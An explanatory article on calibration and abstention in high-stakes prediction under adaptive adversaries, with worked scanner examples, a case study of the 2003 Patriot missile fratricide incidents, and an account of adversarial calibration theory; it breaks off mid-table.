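# Calibration and abstention in high-stakes prediction when adversaries adapt

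## What it means for a forecast to be calibrated and for a system to abstain

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. A prediction system abstains when it declines to predict on a particular input and either leaves it undecided or passes it to a person. Both ideas are older than modern machine learning. G. W. Brier published his score for probability forecasts in a weather journal in 1950, and work on machines that decline to classify goes back at least to C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970.

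Calibration and abstention matter most where errors do serious harm, as in missile defence, malware detection and intelligence analysis. In these fields, an opponent gains when a prediction fails, and can watch the system and change tactics. A good record against the opponent's old tactics may therefore be a poor guide to how the system will handle the next attack.

### Calibration, and what it leaves out

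If a forecaster is calibrated, about 70% of all the events to which it gives probability 0.7 should occur, as Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026) explain in *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments*. To see how to measure miscalibration, suppose a hypothetical scanner gives each of 50 files a probability of being malicious, and analysts later determine which files are malicious.

| Stated probability | Files | Malicious | Observed frequency | Gap | Files × gap | Sum of squared errors |
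|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0.10 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 0.20 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| All | 50 | 23 | 46% | | 6.0 | 10.9 |

The calibration error is the gap between each stated probability and the observed frequency, multiplied by the number of times the forecaster used that probability and summed over all the stated probabilities. For this scanner it is 6.0 as a total over 50 rounds, or 0.12 as an average per round. The literature uses both forms. Liu and colleagues report totals over T rounds. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) uses an average per round and squares each gap before weighting it, which gives 0.02 here.

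The Brier score is the average, over all files, of the squared difference between the stated probability that a file is malicious and the outcome, which is 1 for a malicious file and 0 for a harmless one. Lower scores are better. At a stated probability of 90%, a malicious file adds 0.01 to the sum of squared differences and a harmless file adds 0.81. The sum for the 50 files in the table is 10.9, so the Brier score is 0.218.

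Now suppose another scanner assigns 46% to every file. Since 46% of the files are malicious, its calibration error is zero, but it is useless for deciding which file to open. Its Brier score reflects this: at 0.248, it is worse than the miscalibrated scanner's. Foster and Hart give a starker example, in which it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

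The reason is that the Brier score is the sum of the average squared calibration gap and what Foster and Hart call refinement, which is the average variance of outcomes within each group of cases that received the same forecast. For the scanner in the table, the sum is 0.020 + 0.198 = 0.218. If its operators relabel every 10% as 20% and every 90% as 70%, the calibration term falls to zero but refinement stays at 0.198, because relabelling moves no file from one group to another. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) further splits refinement into the Brier score of the base-rate forecast (0.248) minus resolution (0.050), which measures how far the groups' frequencies differ from the base rate. A forecaster who always states the base rate has a resolution of zero.

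Judging systems by calibration error alone can therefore be badly misleading. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, re-examined a recalibration method for image classifiers that earlier work had ranked best by calibration error. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the method cut miscalibration to about a seventh of its former value but more than doubled the Brier score and lowered accuracy from 95% to 89%. On the harder CIFAR-100, with a hundred classes, accuracy fell from 78% to 48%. Judging by the Brier score alone can also mislead, because a model with a low score can still be poorly calibrated (*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, 2025).

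Calibration still matters because people often act on the probability itself. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) describes a patient whose true risk of lung cancer is 30%. The prediction "no cancer" will probably be right, but a doctor who knows that the risk is 30% might choose a very different care plan.

### When to refuse

A system that can abstain needs a confidence score, a number it uses to decide which of its predictions to trust. The score need not be a calibrated probability. Usually the system answers when the score is above a threshold and abstains otherwise. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons to abstain, ambiguity and novelty. An ambiguous input is of a familiar kind, but it falls where the classes overlap or the model fits badly. A novel input is unlike anything in the training data, and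 inputs built to mislead the classifier can be novel in this sense. The distinction matters in practice because a score that detects ambiguity can fail to detect novelty.

Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system predicts rather than abstains, and selective risk is the error rate on those inputs. With C right answers and E wrong ones out of N inputs, coverage is (C + E)/N and selective risk is E/(C + E). Selective risk is undefined for a system that always abstains, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes, because the formula divides by zero. This is one reason a low selective risk means little unless coverage is also reported.

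Another invented scanner gives 100 verdicts ("malicious" or "harmless"), each at one of three levels of confidence. For each row, the two columns on the right show the results if the scanner answers every case down to that row and abstains on the rest.

| Confidence score | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50 | 48 | 96% | 50% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 30 | 24 | 80% | 80% | 10% |
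| 0.80 | 20 | 12 | 60% | 100% | 16% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. In this case, selective risk rises from 4% to 16% as the scanner issues more verdicts in which it has less confidence. The curve shows the available trade-offs, but the choice among them depends on how much harm errors and abstentions cause.

Suppose that an error carries a loss of 10, refusing to answer and sending the case to human review carries a loss of 1, and a right answer carries no loss. If the system has probability q of being right, the expected loss from answering is 10 × (1 − q), which is less than 1 when q > 0.9. Under Chow's rule, the system should therefore answer only when its chance of being right is at least 90% (at exactly 90%, the two options have the same expected loss). *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives a general form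 of the rule, in which the tolerable chance of error depends on the ratio (loss from refusing − loss from a right answer)/(loss from an error − loss from a right answer), which is 1/10 here.

High-stakes errors are seldom equally bad in both directions, so the thresholds for abstaining should reflect the loss from each. Suppose a missed piece of malware carries a loss of 50, a false alarm 10, and a human review 1. The scanner should then call a file harmless only when the probability that it is malicious is below 2%, call it malicious only when that probability is above 90%, and send everything in between to a person. Review is not always worthwhile. With two classes and a loss of 10 for either error, a coin toss loses 5 on average, so a review that loses more than 5 is never worth using.

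*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that a system using Chow's rule only has to determine whether a probability is above or below the threshold. With a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. But the system does have to get the side of the threshold right, and the rule assumes the probabilities are exact. Hendrickx and colleagues consider the rule unsuitable for scores that a model has estimated from data, and prefer to set the threshold from measured error rates.

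### Calibration and ranking do different jobs

The scanner with 100 verdicts gives scores that are too high, and a threshold of 0.90 accepts all 80 verdicts scored 0.99 or 0.95. Eight of these are wrong, at a cost of 80, and reviewing the other 20 verdicts adds 20. The total is 100, the same as the cost of reviewing every file without the scanner.

Replacing the scores with the observed shares changes 0.99 to 0.96, 0.95 to 0.80, and 0.80 to 0.60, which makes calibration perfect on these 100 verdicts. The threshold of 0.90 then accepts only the top 50 verdicts. Their two errors add 20 to the total loss and the 50 reviews add 50, so the total is 70, which is 30 less than with the original scores.

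Yet the order of the verdicts did not change. An operator who had fixed coverage at 50%, perhaps because there were enough analysts for 50 reviews, would have refused the same files before and after. The two errors in the top group also stay there, whatever number is assigned to the group. Calibration helps an operator set the right threshold, but the best possible outcome at any given coverage depends on ranking quality, which is how well the scores place wrong predictions below right ones.

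Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, make this point in general form. They compare classifiers with a perfect ranking, which accepts every right answer before any wrong one. The scanner is right on 84 of 100 files, so with a perfect ranking it could answer 84% of inputs without error, but its actual selective risk at 80% coverage is 10%. Recalibration that preserves the order cannot narrow this gap. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling (dividing a network's raw outputs by a single constant before converting them to probabilities) improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed it most, because this changes the order.

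There are minor exceptions. With several classes, temperature scaling can reorder predictions slightly, sometimes for the better. Methods that merge many scores into a few bins can make the ordering worse, because the choice among tied inputs becomes arbitrary.

### When the world changes

All the arithmetic so far assumes that future files will resemble the ones used to measure the error rates. Distribution shift is a change between the data used to build a system and the data it receives in use. It comes in three kinds.

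In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of two social media platforms where the mix of posts differs, but a given post probably expresses the same sentiment on either. In label shift, the base rates change but each class looks the same as before, as when malware becomes more common among submitted files. A classifier's stated probabilities are then biased towards the old base rate, according to *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), so a system can lose its calibration even when malicious files look the same as before. In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes, which effectively alters the definitions of the classes, according to *ADAPT* (2025). For example, a set of features that used to indicate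 a harmless program may now indicate a new family of malware.

Real cases mix the three. *Transcending Transcend* (2020), a paper on malware classification, notes that it can be extremely difficult to tell how much error each kind has caused, and that security researchers usually call all of them "concept drift". Abstention offers only partial protection. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on increasingly corrupted images and on cancer slides from a hospital system outside the training data. The classifiers were, in their words, "over-confidently wrong", and abstention became worse at setting the hard cases aside.

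### When an opponent reacts

Theorists model the source of the outcomes as an adversary, even where nobody is hostile. An oblivious adversary fixes all its moves before the interaction starts, while an adaptive adversary chooses each move after seeing what the system did before. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with the weather, which forecasts do not affect, and the stock market, where other traders respond to what an investor does. An oblivious adversary can still know the forecaster's algorithm in advance, as it does in the model that Liu and colleagues use, but it cannot revise its plan during the game.

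In security, the shift can be a response to the system. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) lists three characteristics of such drift: only the malicious class changes, the change depends on which classifier the defender has deployed, and attackers always intend the change to defeat that classifier.

This is worse than ordinary drift for a system that relies on refusal. When the world merely drifts, nothing need tie the new errors to the confidence score, and some of them will fall among the doubtful cases that the system sends for review. An attacker has no use for an attempt that ends in review. Attackers who can probe the system keep the attempts that pass and drop the others, so the errors gather where the system is confident. (Drift without a deliberate attack can also produce this pattern, as Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On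 the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, found for one Android detector.)

*When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) presents a small model of the process. An operator announces a classifier and a refusal rule, and agents then alter how they appear to the classifier. Moving farther takes more effort, and agents gain only if the classifier decides in their favour. Each agent for whom the gain is worth the effort moves to the nearest point that receives a favourable decision. In the simplest version, agents are spread evenly between −2 and 2, those above zero deserve a favourable decision, and the classifier refuses to decide on anyone less than a distance T from zero.

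Let T be 0.5, and suppose no agent benefits from moving further than 1. If nobody manipulates, the classifier makes no errors and refuses a quarter of the agents. Once agents manipulate, everyone between −0.5 and 0.5 moves to exactly 0.5, so the refusal zone empties and coverage rises to 100%. One agent in eight now gets a favourable answer without deserving it. An operator who monitored only the refusal rate would think the inputs had become easier.

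The same model shows how refusal can deter undeserving agents. If the operator widens the zone to T = 1, these agents no longer gain by moving to the accepted side. The errors vanish, but the operator refuses the quarter of agents who lie between −1 and 0. Alkarmi and colleagues find this threshold best whenever the penalty for a refusal is less than half the penalty for an error. Setting it requires the operator to know how far opponents can move and still gain, which is hard to determine for a real attacker.

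An adaptive adversary also makes the usual way of testing a change unreliable. Engineers can replay last year's inputs through a new threshold and count the errors, but the adversary chose those inputs in response to the old threshold. Arora and colleagues raise this objection to the standard performance measure in online learning, which compares a learner with the best fixed action in hindsight without accounting for how the adversary would have responded to that action. Similarly, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* reports that attack detectors which look convincing against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows how they work.

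In most high-stakes settings, a person reviews the system's output before anyone acts on it, and the losses in Chow's rule are based on the assumption that this review catches the errors. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny. Where this bias is strong, a wrong answer with a confidence score high enough to pass the threshold can just as easily get past the operator.

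## The Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of US Army Patriot missile batteries had about a minute, perhaps less, to catch a confident error by their equipment. Patriot is an air-defence system made by the American company Raytheon. A battery has a radar, launchers and a control station. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), software calculates the altitude, speed and path of each object the radar follows, classifies it as a friendly or hostile aircraft or as some type of missile, and shows the result as an icon on a screen.

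The system needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can still abort an interceptor in flight. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who led the Army's study of how the crews had performed, describes these controls in *Patriot Wars* (2017). *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reports that crews in both wars with Iraq used the automatic mode against ballistic missiles and monitored it.

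### Three encounters

Just before three in the morning on 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew fired, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, notes that the crew had complied with the rules for self-defence.

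The Patriot software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because programmers had based them on the many designs available worldwide. The Tornado met those criteria as it began its descent. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also concluded that if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

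Accounts differ on how long the crew could have waited before deciding. The British board put it at about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the engagement. The board's is probably more reliable, because it had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries.

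On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired first and disabled the battery with a radar-seeking (anti-radiation) missile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. Nobody was hurt.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had units put their launchers on standby. They left the software in automatic mode. On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from near Karbala. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to its command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery reported a missile and concluded that it was one of the targets. According to a US Central Command summary reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004),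 this agreement made operators "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. Patriot units launched two interceptors, killing one of the pilots, Lieutenant Nathan White.

According to Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered the launch, but in Hawley's account nobody decided to fire. Electromagnetic interference between radars had produced a false track, and the tactical director at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that the batteries should prepare. But the software was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it left standby. The interceptor's seeker then searched for a nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F/A-18. Hawley's team had read the documents of the official inquiries, which gives his version some weight, but the full reports are classified.

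False tracks were not rare. The Register (2004) quoted Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter embedded with a Patriot unit, describing "spurious targets" that appeared on the screens as incoming ballistic missiles. Some of these were friendly aircraft, and others corresponded to nothing in the sky.

### How far to believe a missile label

By Hawley's count, US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) also counts the F-16 incident, which gives 3 out of 12, or 25%, although that battery never launched. Both percentages are based on very few cases. If the 11 engagements were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the 18% would run from about 2% to 52%.

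The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted how crowded the sky was. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. The Board described this as a 4,000-to-1 ratio of friendly to enemy, though its figures give a ratio closer to 4,600 to 1.

Suppose a classifier labels 99% of missiles correctly and mislabels 0.1% of aircraft as missiles. These rates are invented because Patriot's real ones are not public. The table shows how reliable the classifier's missile labels are as aircraft become more common.

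| Aircraft per missile | Correct missile labels | False missile labels | Share of missile labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 0.99 | 4 | 20% |

A missile label is almost certainly right when missiles and aircraft are equally common, but the same classifier's missile label is probably wrong when aircraft outnumber missiles 4,000 to 1. Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. In the second case the classifier still labels about 99.9% of all objects correctly, because nearly all of them are aircraft and it labels nearly all aircraft correctly.

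Patriot's record was better than that of the hypothetical classifier. A false-label rate of 0.1% per flight would have produced 41 false missile labels over the war. The batteries shot at two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 flights, though Riggs's account shows that there were more false labels than shots. The Board estimated that, with 60 batteries, the possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions, so the error rate per observation was even lower. Even so, almost one engagement in five was a mistake. Reducing that share to 1%, with nine real missiles to shoot at, would have required Patriot to fire at no more than about one friendly aircraft per 450,000 flights.

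### Correcting for the base rate in the field

The general correction is Bayes' rule in the form used for odds:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds that an object is a missile, before the software labels it, are 1 to 4,000 here. The likelihood ratio is the rate at which missiles receive the missile label divided by the rate at which aircraft do, or 0.99/0.001 = 990. The posterior odds are therefore 990/4,000, or about 0.25 to 1, so an object labelled a missile has about a 20% probability of being one.

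The same rule can update a system's output probability. Suppose engineers calibrated the classifier on equal numbers of missiles and aircraft, so that it outputs a 99.9% probability of a missile when it classifies an object as one. They convert this to odds of 990 to 1 and multiply by the ratio of the prior odds of a missile in the field to those in the tests. The resulting probability is again 20%.

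This remedy for label shift fails when the classes also look different, as they sometimes did in Iraq. John Pike, director of the think tank GlobalSecurity.org, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned on so many Patriot batteries operating close together. If having so many batteries nearby caused the interference, tests with fewer batteries would have produced fewer false tracks, and a likelihood ratio measured in those tests would have been too high. A false track is also neither a missile nor an aircraft, so a calculation with only those two classes omits it.

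Operators would also need to know the prior odds at the time, but the 4,000-to-1 ratio comes from totals known only after the war. Planners could estimate how many flights the coalition would make, but Iraq chose how many missiles to launch and when. It could have fired nine in one minute, and a crew that kept discounting its missile labels by a factor of 4,000 might have let them all through. A usable prior would have to depend on the kind of threat, the place and the latest warnings from other sensors.

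A rough prior of this kind could have been estimated for the Tornado. Anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft, and the Los Angeles Times reported that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. If there had been one such missile for every 100,000 friendly flights, the invented classifier's missile labels would have been right about 1% of the time. The British board's proposal to base the criteria on Iraq's known weapons would have used the same information more crudely. Narrower criteria could also miss a weapon that nobody knew Iraq had.

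If two batteries make errors independently, a second missile label multiplies the odds by another 990 and raises the probability from 20% to 99.6%. But if a single source of interference produces both labels, the probability stays near 20%. On 2 April, the operators took the second report as strong confirmation. The missing IFF reply on 23 March was not independent evidence either, because the software already used a missing reply as one of its criteria for identifying hostile missiles. A crew that saw the missile symbol and then treated the missing reply as further evidence was counting the same fact twice.

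### Why the batteries fired

The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's operating protocol was a poor match for the conditions. The protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach that would suit a heavy missile attack. Hawley traces this approach to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from that system. Patriot works in lower, more cluttered air, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, the guidance was to avoid the automatic mode.

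Patriot seemed to do very well against Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army came out of the war very confident in the automatic mode, Hawley writes, and then reduced the training and experience of its crews. But by 1992 a congressional investigation had concluded that Patriots had brought down no more than four of 47 Scuds. If that is correct, crews in 2003 had learned to trust the system partly because of interceptions that had not happened.

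Patriot crews had learned little about the system's failures. Hawley's 2007 report says that operational tests had shown the software misclassifying aircraft, but that this information did not reach training or battle procedures. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* records that the system targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 evaluation and did so again, in simulation, in an April 2002 exercise. The British board noted that the crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than on identifying false alarms.

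Other causes involved equipment. The Board found that encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power, that gave its crew no warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery could contact its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The British board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the battery's crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

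Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues that the decisive errors came much earlier, in how the Pentagon buys software. Under the waterfall model, a contractor fixes the requirements, builds the system and then tests it. Soldiers give feedback only near the end, when changing the design is too expensive. Ding traces the Patriot's problems back to at least 1985, when Raytheon won a contract to modernise the software. Developers left faults for operators to handle, and nobody checked until late in the process whether operators could do so. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have made much difference, because they would still have had very little time and information to decide whether to overrule the software.

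Ding's account explains well why a known fault survived for years. It is less convincing on the crews, at least for the Tornado, since the British board found that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. Training crews to engage early therefore mattered in its own right. Ding's doubts seem better founded for the F/A-18, because two batteries and a command centre all had the same false picture, and a more sceptical operator would have needed another source to contradict it.

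Hawley, who criticised the crews' training more than anyone, warned against laying too much blame on the crews. They did what the Army had trained them to do, and he attributed their apparent shortcomings to decisions developers, trainers and commanders had made years before. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptors after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the board's reasoning hindsight bias. Central Command said in 2004 that it would take no disciplinary action.

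### The Navy's approach, and the *Vincennes*

If the Army's habits were to blame, a service with different habits and similar equipment should have done better. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's shipboard air-defence system. Both systems can identify a threat and launch at it without human input, and an operator can halt the engagement in either. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. In the Navy, several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. Their training material warns them that the equipment may be faulty.

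Using a less automatic mode does not by itself keep a person in control, because an operator who approves whatever the software proposes adds delay without protecting against its errors. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the wrong classification.

The services also differ less than they seem to. According to the 1991 Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote, IFF may malfunction and sailors should gather more information about a contact. But if time is short and no correct reply arrives, they must assume the contact is an enemy, which is the conclusion the Patriot crew reached about the Tornado.

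Three years before that manual, on 3 July 1988, the Navy cruiser USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. About four minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. Aegis correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, as an airliner does after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them and took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

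Kahn and colleagues conclude that people trained to be sceptical of a system can still misread it under extreme stress. Ding puts more weight on the Aegis display, which did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so sailors had to compare successive altitudes in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer with combat experience, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this. One later reconstruction suggests that Aegis also reassigned the airliner's track number to a US Navy aircraft coming in to land on a carrier. Sailors who asked about the old number would then have received an accurate report of the Navy aircraft's descent instead of information about the airliner.

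A ship can therefore shoot down an airliner even when its data are right and its crew is trained to decide for itself. The comparison cannot show which service's approach is safer overall, because Kahn and colleagues do not give the number of objects each system tracked or the number it misjudged. More recent events do not favour the Navy. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* reports that a Navy investigation found that several mistakes in quick succession had contributed, along with hurried training and equipment faults that went back much further.

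### What changed afterwards

The quickest and most drastic change came after the F/A-18 incident, when the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without specific permission for each engagement, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often no time to get permission when a ballistic missile is on its way, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of use. No further missiles came, so it remains unknown how much the rule would have weakened the defence against them. A similar restriction was still in force when he wrote in 2017.

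*Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a feature called Weapon Safe that the Army added later. With Weapon Safe on, an operator must explicitly consent before the system engages a track. This prevents automatic launches, as standby did, but lets the launchers stay ready. Under the earlier arrangement, an officer could not ready the launchers without also lifting the block on firing.

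Training now includes incidents like those of 2003 and teaches operators how to check the system's classifications. The Army also tried out a larger battalion command post, reasoning that two people in a van should no longer make these decisions. The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

The results were mixed. Hawley described mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, as "still all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of software meant to correct the wartime problems. He reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script, and that total training time had not risen substantially.

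### Whether a probability or a refusal would have helped

Published descriptions of the Patriot display mention icons for categories of object but no probabilities. If the display had shown a calibrated 20% beside the missile symbol, firing could still have been the better choice for a crew that had to either fire or hold. An unintercepted missile could kill thousands and a mistaken shot fewer than ten, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). A less extreme comparison uses the Scud that killed 28 soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran in 1991, after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. If a missile would kill 28 people, the aircraft carries two, and interceptors always hit, then at 20% holding fire leads to 5.6 expected deaths and firing leads to 1.6. Under these assumptions, firing is the better choice whenever the probability of a missile is above about 7%.

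At 1%, the illustrative figure for an anti-radiation missile, the same arithmetic favours holding fire. A probability that took account of the absent Iraqi air force might therefore have saved the Tornado, even if the crew had weighed the losses this way. It would have had to be on the screen already, because the crew could not have calculated it in a minute while a missile appeared to be approaching. For the F/A-18, a displayed probability could have made things worse, because software that treated the two batteries' reports as independent would have shown a figure close to 100%.

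Abstaining carries an unusual risk in missile defence, because a missile may hit while the case awaits review. The standby order was a form of abstention, and so was the Air Force's later ban, which protected aircraft by giving up most of the defence against missiles. Under a narrower rule, operators could have held fire on doubtful tracks and passed them to someone with better information. On 23 March that would have meant the battalion headquarters, reached by radio relay, and there may not have been time to get an answer. But according to the British board, the Tornado's own change of course would probably have removed the missile label if the operators had waited, even without an answer from headquarters.

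## Forecasting against an adversary who chooses the outcomes

Correcting a missile label by Bayes' rule requires a base rate, and in 2003 that rate depended on how many missiles Iraq chose to launch and when. A forecaster in that position can still try to state probabilities that match the observed frequencies whatever the opponent does, which is a weaker goal than knowing the odds. Since the 1980s, statisticians and game theorists have studied how far this is possible, and several of the best results date from 2026.

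Forecasting against an adversary can be modeled as a game of T rounds. In each round, the forecaster states a probability that an event will happen, and the adversary decides whether it happens. Each then sees what the other chose. The adversary knows the forecaster's algorithm and the whole history, but it must commit to an outcome before seeing the current forecast. The forecaster cannot abstain in any round, and it learns every outcome, which most operators cannot count on.

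In this section, calibration error is a total over T rounds unless labeled an average, and gaps are counted in events. If the forecaster said 30% in 200 rounds and the event happened in 70 of them, the gap is 70 − 60 = 10 events.

### Why every deterministic forecaster fails

A deterministic forecaster computes each forecast from the history alone, so an adversary who knows the algorithm can work out the forecast in advance. The adversary can then make the event happen whenever the forecast is below one half and prevent it otherwise.

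Suppose a deterministic forecaster states a probability p in n of the T rounds. If p is below one half, the adversary makes the event happen all n times, and the gap between the predicted and actual counts is n(1 − p), which is more than n/2. If p is one half or more, the adversary prevents the event every time, and the gap is np, which is at least n/2. Summing over every p gives an error of at least T/2, or 0.5 per round on average. A forecaster who always says 50% never has an error above T/2, so no deterministic method has a better worst case.

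A. P. Dawid and David Oakes each published a version of this impossibility in 1985. Dawid had shown earlier that a coherent Bayesian, who starts from one prior and updates it by the rules of probability, is certain in advance that its forecasts will be calibrated. He had wondered whether any prior would be calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none would. His adversary sees each day's forecast a and sets the chance of rain to f(a), where f is a function for which f(a) never equals a. On days with a forecast of a, the frequency of rain settles at f(a), so the forecaster is miscalibrated at every value it keeps using.

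### How randomising rescues calibration

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated against any adversary. The adversary knows the algorithm, and therefore the odds of each forecast, but not which forecast will be drawn. Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that many journal editors rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the technical report.

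*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives what it describes as the simplest method so far. The forecaster uses a grid of probabilities, such as 0%, 10% and 20%, up to 100%. For each probability, the forecaster tracks the gap between how many events happened after that forecast and how many the forecast implied. If any gap is zero, the forecaster states that probability. A forecast of 0% can only be too low and one of 100% can only be too high, so if no gap is zero, there must be two neighbours on the grid where the lower forecast has been too low and the higher one too high. The forecaster picks between these two at random, giving the larger chance to the one whose gap is closer to zero.

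Suppose the 40% forecasts have been followed by three more events than they implied, and the 50% forecasts by one fewer. The forecaster then says 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4. The method limits the sum of the squared gaps, which is 9 + 1 = 10 for these two forecasts. In this round, the sum rises on average by 0.43 if the event happens and by 0.38 if it does not, so the adversary gains almost nothing from its choice. The average error can stay large only if the sum grows much faster than this.

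If the adversary saw the forecast before choosing the outcome, it would cause the event after a forecast of 40% and prevent it after 50%, and the average rise would be 1.93. The guarantee therefore holds only if the forecast stays secret until the adversary has chosen. An attacker who can run the same software with the same random seed can predict the forecast, as in the deterministic case, and can always win.

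Foster and Hart suggest calling this method "backcasting". They point out that "forecasting" is misleading because the method doesn't predict the next event and only makes new errors offset old ones.

### Hart's proof and the two-thirds power

Sergiu Hart found a short proof of Foster and Vohra's result in 1995, which also gives a convergence rate. The proof starts with a forecaster who knows the adversary's strategy, including how the adversary randomizes. This forecaster knows the true chance of the event in every round and only needs to announce it.

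To have enough rounds at each stated value, it rounds the chance to the nearest of N evenly spaced probabilities. Two kinds of error remain:

- Rounding moves each forecast by at most 1/(2N), so over T rounds it contributes at most T/(2N).
- Chance makes the number of events differ from its expected value. A forecast used n times has a typical fluctuation of at most ½√n. If the forecaster uses all N values equally often, each gets T/N rounds, and the N fluctuations add up to at most ½√(NT). Hart shows that uneven use cannot make this bound worse.

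A finer grid reduces the rounding error but leaves fewer rounds at each value for chance to average out. With a million rounds, the trade-off looks like this:

| Grid points (N) | Rounding error | Random fluctuation | Total error | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
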